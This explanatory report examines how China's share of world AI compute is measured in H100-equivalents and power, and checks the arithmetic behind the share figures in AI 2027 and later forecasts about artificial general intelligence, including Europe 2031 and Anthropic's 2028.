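# Estimates of China's Share of World AI Compute in AGI Scenario Forecasts

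## What a country's share of AI compute measures

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. China's share is the compute it has divided by the world's total, China included. Forecasters use this share in detailed scenarios of how very capable AI might arrive. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the course of advanced AI, published the best known of these scenarios, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In *Compute Forecast*, the supplement on the scenario's chip assumptions, Dean (2025) puts China's share at around 12 percent. Most of the independent evidence for checking such estimates comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes open datasets on AI chips, their owners and their users.

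A country's share of AI compute is its compute divided by the world's. The hard part is deciding what to count in each total, and two careful estimates can differ twofold just because they count different things.

### What AI chips do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Modern AI models consist mostly of large grids of numbers, and running a model means repeatedly multiplying those grids by other numbers. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do far more of them at once than an ordinary processor can. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips all work this way.

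Developers use compute to train a model, try out ideas for the next one, and run the finished product for customers (inference). Dean guesses that in 2024 OpenAI used 40 percent of its compute for training runs, about a third to serve customers, and most of the rest to generate artificial training data. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 percent of all spending at the leading AI companies that give a breakdown, and the heads of most major developers have said they would buy more chips if they could get them.

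A country's share of AI compute depends partly on its access to a few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor and is the chip's most expensive component. A country that loses access to these suppliers can't easily replace them, however much money it has.

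### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips would be a poor way to measure a country's AI compute, since a new chip may do several times the work of one from three years earlier. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the processing performance of one H100, the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the recipe. Take the peak number of operations per second on a chip's specification sheet, divide by the H100's figure, and multiply by the number of chips:

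H100e = number of chips × (chip's rated operations per second ÷ H100's rated operations per second)

Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. In 8-bit operations, each number is eight binary digits long. The precision matters because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long.

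Dean uses a slightly different measure, total processing performance, which also appears in US export rules. It multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 does roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 16,000, close to the 15,800 that Dean uses. It does twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same result, so Dean's measure and Epoch AI's mostly agree. They differ for chips with no 8-bit mode, because Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rating instead. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but couldn't use shorter numbers would count as half an H100e for Epoch AI and a whole one for Dean.

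Dean and Epoch AI also differ in which AI chips they count. Dean counts any chip above a minimum performance, set just below that of Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. Epoch AI's sales data cover only the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so they leave out any chips from smaller Chinese designers.

All of this depends on specification sheets, which are patchy for Chinese chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites published ratings for Huawei's Ascend 910B that range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The chip's rated performance is therefore between 0.28 and 0.4 times that of an H100, which doesn't account for how well it works in practice. For the newer 910C, the paper reports finding no 8-bit rating and assumes it is about double the 16-bit one.

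A chip's performance in practice also depends on several things that the H100e formula omits. The most important is probably memory bandwidth, the speed at which data move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. When a model writes text, the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory for every word or part of a word, and the arithmetic units may spend much of their time waiting. The Washington think tank IFP describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. In Dean's table, the H200 has a third more bandwidth than the H100, but the two chips are about equal in H100e. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has fewer processing cores than the H100 but keeps fast memory, so its H100e figure understates its capacity for inference. Dean uses bandwidth instead of H100e to estimate how many copies of an AI a company could run. The two kinds of capacity can grow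 at very different rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

H100e counts also leave out networking. A large training run spreads over many thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. When US rules barred the H100 from China in 2022, Nvidia made a version called the H800 with a slower link between chips, but an H800 still counts as one H100e. Software also matters, because no program keeps every arithmetic unit busy. For the training figures, Dean assumes that developers get 40 percent of the rated performance, and a team with less mature software would get less from the same hardware.

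Epoch AI's count includes some chips that aren't in use. It counts a chip from roughly when the vendor delivers it, although installation can take weeks or months more, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. It expects retirements to matter little because shipments are growing so fast.

H100e leaves out factors that could make China's real position weaker or stronger than its H100e figure suggests. Slow links between chips and immature software would make it weaker, while a large fleet of H20s would make it stronger for inference. H100e is still the best single unit available, and nearly every estimate uses it.

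### Four choices that change the answer

Suppose a country has 1 million chips, each half as fast as an H100 but drawing the same electrical power, and the rest of the world has 9 million H100s. Measured in H100e, the country has 0.5 million of the world's 9.5 million, or 5.3 percent. Measured by power, its share is 10 percent, because it has 1 million of the world's 10 million chips and they all draw the same amount.

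The choice between performance and power therefore changes the figure by a factor of nearly two. Performance is the better guide to how much AI work a country can do, but analysts also use power because companies disclose it more readily and outsiders can sometimes estimate it for a data centre. Measuring by power overstates the share of a country with less efficient chips. It also understates growth in compute as chips improve. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's reported capacity grows from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, less than tenfold, while its estimated compute in H100e grows about 17-fold. Some power figures also cover only the chips, while a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much.

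Another choice is between **the compute stock and yearly additions**. The stock is all the compute that exists at a given date, and yearly additions are what buyers acquire in one year. Suppose that the following year the world adds 10 million H100e and the invented country gets 1 million of them. Its share of additions is 10 percent, but its share of the stock rises only to 7.7 percent (1.5 million out of 19.5 million), because the stock includes compute from earlier years, when its share was smaller. A change in export policy therefore shows up first in the additions. It soon shows up in the stock too, because the stock grows so quickly. Dean projected that manufacturers would produce 11 million H100e in 2025 and that the world would have 18 million at the end of that year, so more than half the stock would have been under a year old.

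A country's share also depends on whether compute is counted by **ownership, use or location**. An ownership share is the part of world compute that a country's companies and state bodies own. A usage share is the part they use, including what they rent abroad. If the invented country's companies rent 500,000 H100s in foreign data centres, its usage share is 10.5 percent, while its ownership share stays at 5.3 percent. A location share is the part physically in the country. It is also 5.3 percent here, but only because nobody in the example has built a data centre in another country, which real companies often do.

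China's share of AI compute depends on whether an estimate counts chips by owner or by location, so a figure quoted without its definition can easily mislead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI, one of the world's largest users of compute, owns almost none. By this measure, Chinese companies had just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This excludes smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a separate estimate of which countries chips have ended up in since 2022, based on customs records and Chinese production. It puts China's share at about 10 percent.

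The last choice is between **a national total and one project**. A project share is the part of world compute that a single AI developer or national programme can use. If the largest developer in the invented country has a fifth of the 1 million H100e that the country uses, its project share is 2.1 percent. Scenario writers care more about project shares than national totals because a particular company or programme trains the most advanced model. American compute is also divided among many companies. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had the most compute of any developer at the end of 2025, with about 1.7 million H100e, but this was less than a tenth of the world's stock. Much of the rest belonged to companies that use it for search, advertising or cloud customers. A country with a tenth of world compute could therefore in principle give one project more than any American developer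 then had, if it could pool its chips.

### Export controls and the four sources of Chinese compute

China's share would be larger if its companies could buy chips freely. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the controls developed. The first rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which fell just under the limits. In 2023 the Bureau restricted those too by setting thresholds for total processing performance and for performance relative to chip size, and Nvidia brought out the H20. In 2024 the Bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. Selling a controlled chip to China requires a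 licence, which the Bureau has usually refused by default. Since 2025 the Bureau has both loosened and tightened its policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for the H200, and ten months later the Bureau restricted Chinese customers' use of chips in foreign data centres, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

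Under US export controls, Chinese companies have obtained compute from four sources: chips designed by Chinese firms, above all Huawei's Ascend; foreign chips imported legally when US policy allows it; chips smuggled into China in breach of the controls; and remote access to chips rented in other countries. The evidence tends to be weaker when the parties have more to hide. Nvidia's legal sales appear in its accounts, but a smuggled server may leave no record. Remote access increases China's share of compute used but not its share of compute owned. Smuggled chips count toward both shares, but an estimate based only on vendors' sales will assign them to the country named in the paperwork.

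## How AI 2027 arrived at about 12 percent for China

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might overtake people at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. The story follows two fictional developers, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. DeepCent stays behind mostly because it has fewer chips, so the plot depends heavily on how much compute China has. *AI 2027* puts China's share at about 12 percent of the world total in mid-2026.

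The estimate of about 12 percent comes from the supplement by Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's five authors. Dean estimates the world's stock of AI compute, divides it among the companies that own it, works out who uses it, and estimates how much of each user's compute goes to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. A reader can check most of this with simple arithmetic, but some of the figures are inconsistent, and two different quantities both come out at about 12 percent.

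### The world's stock

Dean calculates each year's production from the total area of AI chips that factories turn out and the average performance of a given area:

H100e produced = chip area (in H100-sized chips) × performance per unit of area (H100 = 1)

For 2025 that is 9 million × 1.22, or 11 million H100e. The full projection looks like this:

| Year | H100-sized chips produced | Performance per area | H100e produced | World stock at end of year (H100e) |
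|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 million | 0.66 | 2 million | 4 million |
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 100 million |

Dean estimates that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023, about 60 percent of the market, which gives 2 million in all. For 2024 he gets 3 million from Nvidia and 2 million from everyone else. He checks the 2024 split against spending. The world spent about $180 billion on AI chips that year, and Nvidia's chip revenue was about $100 billion, or 56 percent of that.

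The later rows extend two trends. One is performance per area, which grows 1.35-fold a year, Epoch AI's historical rate. Nvidia's plans fit this rate fairly well. Dean expects the company's Rubin chip to have six times the performance of an H100 and 2.4 times the area, which is 2.5 times the performance per area after three years. Growth of 1.35-fold a year would give about 2.46 times over the same period.

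Dean projects that chip production will grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. He assumes that capacity for both doubles every year, then divides that growth by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make. He doesn't expect a shortage of silicon wafers before 2028, since AI chips took up at most 3 percent of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives growth of about 2.2-fold a year, close to the 2.25-fold growth he projects for the stock.

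The 8.5 million H100e from 2024 plus 11 million new ones add up to 19.5 million, but the last column of the table has 18 million. Part of the difference is probably due to retired chips, because Dean assumes that chips last about four years.

This projection has little effect on China's percentage. Dean starts from each owner's share at the end of 2024 and judges how far it will rise or fall, rather than forecasting Chinese chip purchases and dividing them by the world total. Doubling his projection of world chip production would double China's projected number of chips but leave its 2027 share unchanged. He bases the production model mainly on TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix and assumes that the rest of the market will follow similar trends. The model has no separate line for Chinese factories, which some readers objected to.

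### Who owns the chips

Dean treats China's "Big Four" technology companies, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, as a single owner. Dean estimates that at the end of 2024 they had 9 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 770,000 H100e, while American owners had 82 percent and the rest of the world had 9 percent. Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 the Big Four's share will fall to 8 percent, the American share will rise to 87 percent, and the rest of the world's share will fall to 5 percent.

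He forecasts only a small drop because two pressures roughly cancel out. Export controls make it somewhat harder for the Big Four to buy chips, but he expects the United States to keep enforcing the controls poorly and Chinese factories to produce large quantities of chips about three years behind Nvidia's.

The starting figure of 9 percent is hard to check because Dean gives no table of spending and compute for the Chinese companies. He gives one for the five biggest American buyers, comparing the research firm Omdia's estimates of their 2024 spending on AI servers with the compute he thinks each company gained. Microsoft, for example, spent $32 billion and gained 800,000 H100e, at about $39,000 each.

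Dean's figures for 2025 also leave very little new compute for the Big Four. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI together gain 9.7 million H100e out of world production of 11 million. That leaves 1.3 million for everyone else, including the Big Four, smaller American cloud companies, and buyers in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia. To keep 9 percent of an 18-million stock, the Big Four would need about 850,000 H100e, or two thirds of the remainder. This is possible, but Dean doesn't explain how it would happen, and a dip in China's share in 2025 would fit his American figures better.

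### From owning to using

Dean then divides the world's compute a second time, by user. He assumes that China uses essentially everything the Big Four own. To this he adds half of the compute that belongs to the rest of the world, because much of that is in Malaysia and Singapore, and he thinks Chinese companies probably rent it or smuggle the chips home. For the end of 2024:

9 + (½ × 9) = 13.5 percent

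He rounds this up to 14 percent, which comes to about 1.2 million H100e.

AI 2027's assumption that Chinese companies use half of the rest of the world's compute is a guess. China's share would be 9 percent if they used none of it and 18 percent if they used all of it. That half includes both smuggled chips, which stay in China, and rented chips, which can drop out of China's total as soon as a contract ends or Washington changes a rule.

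For 2027, Dean says that China's share of use "stays at around 13%", without showing a calculation. The 2024 method gives a lower number:

8 + (½ × 5) = 10.5 percent

With a world stock of 100 million H100e, the gap of 2.5 points amounts to 2.5 million H100e, about twice as much compute as he thinks China was using at the end of 2024. The gap might come from smuggling and domestic production. In his discussion of ownership, he says that smuggling to Chinese organisations outside the Big Four makes the total in China significantly higher than the Big Four's 8 percent, and that domestic production is growing too, but he doesn't quantify either.

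Chips owned by smaller Chinese companies, whether smuggled or made in China, could fill the whole gap only if companies everywhere outside China and the United States had no chips of their own. Dean's list of owners covers the whole world, and the 2027 shares already add up to 100 percent, so the smaller Chinese companies' chips can only be in the 5 percent for the rest of the world. Adding all of that to the Big Four's 8 percent gives exactly 13. Chinese companies might instead rent a few million H100e from American owners. The supplement doesn't specify which explanation is correct, and 13 percent may just be the 2024 figure, slightly reduced.

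### The part that goes to AGI

A country's total includes the chips that recommend videos and place advertisements. Dean therefore multiplies each user's share by the fraction that goes to AGI development. For China at the end of 2027 the fraction is 90 percent:

13 × 0.9 = 11.7 percent

This is one of the supplement's two 12 percents. With 10.5 in place of 13, the result would be about 9.5.

The starting figures for this trend are inconsistent. In one passage, China devotes 20 percent of its compute to AGI in late 2024, or about 3 percent of the world's total, which fits its 14 percent share of world compute. A few paragraphs later, the figures for the same period are 40 percent and 2 percent, but 40 percent of 14 is 5.6. Dean also says that xAI uses exactly the compute it owns, yet by 2027 it owns 9 percent of the world's compute and uses 12 percent. The most likely explanation is that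 he revised some numbers and missed others.

The slip doesn't change the 2027 figure, but it changes how much compute China has to shift to AGI to reach it. If the fraction of Chinese compute going to AGI starts at 20 percent, it must rise more than fourfold in three years. Nearly all the growth in China's AGI share, from 3 percent to 12, comes from moving chips to AGI from other work, since China's share of world AI compute falls by a percentage point. If Chinese companies kept giving AGI a fifth of their compute, the 2027 result would be under 3 percent.

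Dean expects American companies to shift in the same direction, with Google going from 30 to 90 percent and Meta from 30 to 80 percent. Each of them can decide this for its own data centres. In China, several competing companies would have to give up most of what they now do with their chips, and in the scenario the government forces them to. The 12 percent therefore also depends on a political event in the story, unlike the 13 percent, which is mainly a forecast about chips.

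The supplement also gives a 12 percent figure in its opening summary, where Dean describes China's share of global compute as roughly constant at "around 12%" while the country unifies its compute in one national effort. This figure refers to the national total, which he gives as 14 and then 13 percent in the body of the text. He doesn't explain the difference.

### How the story uses the numbers

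The scenario itself adopts the version in the summary. By mid-2026, in *AI 2027*, China has kept about 12 percent of world compute by smuggling chips made in Taiwan, buying older ones legally and producing its own. A footnote gives the quantities that the supplement lacks. China has 3 million H100e, up from 1.5 million a year before, and the growth has three parts:

| Source | Chips | H100e | Part of the year's growth |
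|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Ascend 910C | 2 million | 800,000 | 53% |
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 | 30% |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 | about 1 million | 250,000 | 17% |

The parts add up correctly. Each GB300 counts as 7.5 H100e, each 910C as 0.4 and each legal import as 0.25. On these assumptions, one smuggled GB300 adds as much to China's total as 30 legal imports. More than half of the growth depends on Huawei's output, so an error in that figure would affect the estimate most.

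The list excludes rented foreign capacity because the footnote counts chips in China. This may partly explain why AI 2027 gives 12 percent, while Dean's figures for use are 13 and 14 percent.

In the story, the Chinese government responds to its chip shortage by bringing the country's AI research together under DeepCent. It builds the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and from mid-2026 it sends more than 80 percent of new chips there. The CDZ has 2 million H100e, or 40 percent of China's compute, by February 2027, and 5 million, or 60 percent, by August.

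One can calculate China's total at each date from these figures and compare it with the world stock in the supplement. The world figures in the table below assume steady growth between Dean's year-end totals.

| Date in the story | AI compute in China (H100e) | World stock (H100e) | China's share, calculated | China's share, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 1.5 million | 12 million | 12% | none given |
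| Mid-2026 | 3 million | 27 million | 11% | 12% |
| February 2027 | 5 million | 45 million | 11% | none given |
| August 2027 | 8.3 million | 71 million | 12% | 10% |

The footnotes all agree fairly closely with the supplement's 12 percent. However, *AI 2027* puts China's share of the world's compute at 10 percent in August 2027, with OpenBrain at 20 percent and all American companies together at 70 percent. Nothing in the footnotes explains a drop from 12 percent.

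The 10 percent fits DeepCent better than it fits China. Besides the 60 percent of Chinese compute in the CDZ, DeepCent uses another 15 percent at other sites for less sensitive work. Three quarters of China's 8.3 million H100e is 6.2 million, or about 9 percent of the world's stock. Another passage set in the same month gives the 10 percent to DeepCent. AI 2027 seems to treat the company and the country as the same thing by this point. That is understandable in a story where DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute, but the footnotes put its share at three quarters.

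A third version of the 10 percent figure appears in the AI Futures Project's own short summary of the scenario, where the CDZ alone holds that share of the world's AI compute in 2026, about as much as a top American developer. In the full story, however, the CDZ has about 4 percent in February 2027 and 7 percent in August, and it would have had less in 2026. The summary also describes the CDZ's supply as all the new chips that China makes or smuggles in from Taiwan, but in the full story a fifth of new chips initially go elsewhere, and some of the supply is legal. Chinese leaders discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, but the Taiwanese chips in the 2026 count are smuggled.

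The ratio of compute between the two leading projects matters most to the plot. In August 2027, American companies together have seven times as much compute as China, but OpenBrain has only twice as much as DeepCent because the American total is divided among rivals. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent progresses half as fast as OpenBrain at that point, mainly for lack of compute. A plan to give OpenBrain the data centres of other American companies would raise its share from 20 percent to 50 and make the ratio five to one. The scenario's close race therefore depends on China having both about a tenth of the world's compute and a government that can pool most of it. Whether China is pooling its compute is a separate question.

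DeepCent's chips are also less effective than their H100e count suggests, at least at first. They are older and of several incompatible kinds, so DeepCent needs more of them and has more trouble connecting them. AI 2027 treats this as a problem that effort can solve. After China steals one of OpenBrain's models and uses it to work on the software, DeepCent takes about a month to get nearly as much out of its hardware as the Americans do. From then on, the scenario treats the H100e figures as roughly accurate.

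### The 15 percent in "Why America Wins"

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China, and the AI Futures Project replied in a later post, *Why America Wins*. The post gives a simpler division of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024: 75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and 10 percent for everyone else. The group expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027, with smuggling continuing at its current rate and Chinese factories producing more.

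The split matches neither of Dean's breakdowns. His ownership figures for 2024 are 82 percent for America and 9 percent for China's Big Four. His usage figures are about two thirds for America and 14 percent for China. The post is probably counting chips by location. According to a footnote, recent work tracking more than 500 AI supercomputers found the same geographical breakdown. A count by location would also credit China with smuggled chips that never reached the Big Four.

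The AI Futures Project expects the gap to stay the same size for two reasons. It estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without export controls, because they can't easily buy the most cost-effective chips. It also cites public reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025.

If American companies spend four times as much as Chinese companies, and Chinese companies pay 1.6 times the price, the Americans acquire 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as much compute in a year. The United States has only 5 times as much of the existing stock as China (75 percent to 15), so China's share should fall. If the rest of the world buys a tenth of the new chips, the United States gets about 78 percent of them and China about 12. At the production Dean projects for 2025, one year of these purchases would lower China's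 share of the stock from 15 percent to between 13 and 14.

This calculation is rough. The 60 percent compares Chinese prices with what they would be in China without controls, and American buyers may pay something different. Reported spending probably also misses much of the smuggling. Either problem could erase the small difference between 5 and 6.4, so "about the same" is defensible. Still, the post's own inputs support 12 or 13 percent later in the period at least as well as 15.

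These figures also agree with the scenario's chip count. The five American companies in Dean's table spend $213 billion in 2025 and gain 9.7 million H100e, at about $22,000 each. A quarter of that money at 1.6 times the price buys 1.5 million H100e, the same number China adds in the scenario between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The group's estimates are therefore broadly consistent with one another, but this is weak evidence that they are right, since they share authors and probably many sources.

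The AI Futures Project notes that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a large server system, needs about twice the chip area and twice the memory area of Nvidia's equivalent for the same performance, even with processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The gap would probably be wider if Huawei had to rely on Chinese suppliers for both. The group expects the cost penalty to grow if Washington closes the loopholes in its controls, and China's share would then fall unless Chinese companies spent more.

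The post also uses 10 percent for the share of world compute that the AI Futures Project expects China to combine in a national project. The post's wording, "aggregate 10% of their 15% compute share", could be read as a tenth of China's compute, but the next paragraph makes clear that it means 10 percentage points out of the 15, or two thirds. The AI Futures Project expects the leading American project to have 15 to 20 percent, and so forecasts a modest American lead.

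### Why several figures circulate

Someone looking for "the AI 2027 figure" for China can find at least five, all from the same group of authors:

| Figure | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9% | compute that the four largest Chinese technology companies own | end of 2024 to end of 2027 |
| 10% | China's total, DeepCent's compute, the CDZ's, or the national project's, depending on the passage | 2026 and 2027 |
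| 12% | China's total | mid-2026, and the supplement's summary |
| 12% | compute that China devotes to AGI | end of 2027 |
| 13 to 14% | compute that China uses, including rented chips | end of 2024 to end of 2027 |
| 15% | advanced AI chips, probably by location | 2024, and roughly constant to 2027 |

Most of the spread comes from differences in definitions. An estimate that leaves out smuggled and rented chips should be compared with the 8 or 9 percent, and would look far too low beside the 15 percent. Some of the spread comes from loose drafting, especially in the uses of 10 percent. AI 2027 gives no error range for any of these numbers, although Dean calls his work on who owns and uses the world's compute "uncertain but informed" and says public information is limited.

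The 3 million H100e that *AI 2027* places in China in mid-2026 is the most useful figure for checking the scenario against evidence. It has a date and a clear definition, and *AI 2027* gives the number of chips added in the previous year that came from Huawei, smugglers and legal sales.

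## The shares assumed in later scenarios

The main newer estimate comes from *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's prospects in AI, which has China's share of world AI compute rising from about 11 percent in 2026 to about 15 percent in 2031. The 15 percent is taken from the AI Futures Project and is a share of electrical power. Converted to H100e, it would be closer to 7 percent, below the 12 percent in *AI 2027*. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published scenarios of the contest between the United States and China. Both companies treat compute as one of the main factors that will decide it, but neither gives a figure for China's share.

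### The AI Futures Project's newer view

The AI Futures Project published its second large scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030. The turning point is a 2029 deal in which the United States and China agree not to race.

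*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post whose author co-wrote *AI 2027* and some of the new scenario, describes the terms of the deal. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. After 2029, China's share would depend largely on what the two governments had negotiated, so only the years before the deal are comparable with *AI 2027* or with any other forecast of what China could get in open competition.

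Under the deal, the most important figure is how much compute a country could hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. If China had 15 percent of the world's compute and hid the remaining 1.5 percent of its own, the hidden part would be about 0.2 percent of the world total. The group calculates that a secret project with so little compute would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave China a decisive advantage.

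China's share before the deal still affects whether it would sign. The AI Futures Project finds it plausible that China would agree, partly because China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. That reason gets weaker the more compute China has by 2029.

*Europe 2031* makes two assumptions about compute that differ from those of April 2025. For both, it cites work that the AI Futures Project had not yet published, probably *Compute in Plan A*, the compute supplement to *AI 2040*.

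One is slower growth in the world total. The group's 2025 forecast had world AI compute reaching 435 gigawatts by 2030, while *Europe 2031* has about 370 gigawatts in 2031. Growth falls from a historical 3.4-fold a year to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. The main cause is a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Dean had named memory and packaging as the limits, but he ruled out a shortage of silicon wafers only until 2028, so the newer view mostly adds a limit that takes effect after his forecast ends.

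China's share also rises in the newer work, whereas Dean had it falling by about a percentage point between 2024 and 2027 and the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* had it staying at 15 percent. *Europe 2031* gives no reason for the rise beyond the citation. The EUV shortage is one plausible reason. Chinese factories already have to do without EUV machines, so a shortage would slow only the factories that supply American companies. China's share could then rise even if its chips got no closer to Nvidia's.

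### From 11 percent to 15

*Europe 2031* puts China's current share at 11 percent, based on Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips, with compute measured in gigawatts. A footnote gives the unrounded figure as 11.5 percent and adds that China's share is only about 5 percent in H100e, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. *Europe 2031* still uses gigawatts because its intended readers are policymakers who have to plan power grids, and because its main comparison is between Europe and the United States, which use the same hardware.

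That is a reasonable choice for a scenario about Europe, but it makes the figure for China easy to misread. The two shares for 2026 give a rough conversion. China has 11.5 units of power for every 88.5 elsewhere, and 5 units of performance for every 95 elsewhere:

(11.5 ÷ 88.5) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) ≈ 2.5

Chinese companies therefore use about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else. If that were still true in 2031, 15 percent of the world's gigawatts would be:

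15 ÷ (15 + 85 × 2.5) ≈ 6.6 percent of its H100e

If Chinese chips became as efficient as American ones, both shares would be 15 percent. The scenario's figure for 2031 could therefore correspond to about 7 to 15 percent in H100e, or less than 7 percent if the efficiency gap widens. Only the top of that range is above the 12 percent in *AI 2027*.

The scenario assumes that China's AI data centre capacity grows sixteenfold, from about 3.5 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 56 gigawatts in 2031. World capacity grows twelvefold over the same period, from about 30 gigawatts to roughly 370, so China's share rises from 11.5 to 15 percent.

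To hold 15 percent of the world's AI compute in 2031, China would have to acquire just over 15 percent of the capacity added by then. Its starting share has little effect on the result, since more than nine tenths of the 2031 stock would be new. If China started with 5 percent of the gigawatts and acquired the same share of the additions, it would still end up with more than 14 percent. The 15 percent is therefore mainly an assumption about how many chips China will make and buy over the next five years, and *Europe 2031* doesn't separate domestic chips from imported ones.

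The scenario checks its world total of 370 gigawatts against the supply of EUV machines. Building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, it assumes about 700 of these machines by 2031, which could in theory produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went to AI chips, the result would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly above the scenario's total. This is a useful check on most of the world's supply, but it can't support the figure for China, because it leaves out any chips that Chinese factories make without EUV machines.

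China's share is 13.5 percent in the scenario's epilogue, where Europe pursues a much more ambitious compute policy and reaches 15 percent of the world total. Most of Europe's gain comes from the United States, which loses about 9 percentage points, while China loses about 1.5. In the scenario, China loses share because some American chips go to Europe instead of China, but the effect is small because China is separating its chip supply from the West. The default scenario must therefore include some continuing American exports to China, enough that losing part of them would reduce China's compute by more than 5 gigawatts.

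The 11 and 15 percent figures are also hard to read as a trend because they may count different things. The 11 percent is an ownership share that leaves out smuggled chips. The 15 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, which has previously counted smuggled chips and has given some shares by location and others by use. *Europe 2031* doesn't specify which definition the 15 percent uses, or whether it was measured in gigawatts. The AI Futures Project's earlier figures were in H100e. If the 15 percent is too, the comparable starting point is 5 percent, and China's share would have to triple. If the 15 percent includes smuggled chips, some of the rise comes from the difference in what the two groups count.

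### The gap in Anthropic's and OpenAI's scenarios

*2028*, published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, compares two futures. In one, the US government has tightened export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, it hasn't tightened them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

Neither scenario includes a figure for China's share. The closest is a ratio Anthropic cites from an outside study, in which the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if restrictions on China's access to American compute were stronger. Assuming the United States has 70 to 85 percent of the world's compute, this ratio implies that China has 6 to 8 percent.

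An 11-to-1 gap is wider than the AI Futures Project's figures of five to one in *Why America Wins* and seven to one for August 2027 in *AI 2027*. It may be close to the gap in *Europe 2031*, where the United States has a bit less than 70 percent of the world's gigawatts in 2031 and China has 15 percent. That is a ratio of about 4.6 to one in power, and converting it to performance with the same factor of 2.5 gives between 11 and 12 to one.

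The match is partly a coincidence, because Anthropic's ratio assumes tighter controls and *Europe 2031* doesn't. Anthropic also doesn't specify a unit or a year for its ratio.

Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it competes with Chinese developers, and it uses the paper to argue for stopping them from getting American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres. The 11-to-1 ratio is for a future in which Washington adopts the policy Anthropic recommends. The ratio may be right, but the paper gives no matching ratio for a future in which Washington does nothing, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap would come from the policy.

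Anthropic also cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The source is probably the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which gives the same two figures, and about 5 percent for 2025. The Council's analysis also argues for keeping the export controls.

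These percentages compare one Chinese company's yearly output with one American company's, so they don't measure China's share of world compute. They also leave out everything China imports, smuggles or rents. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

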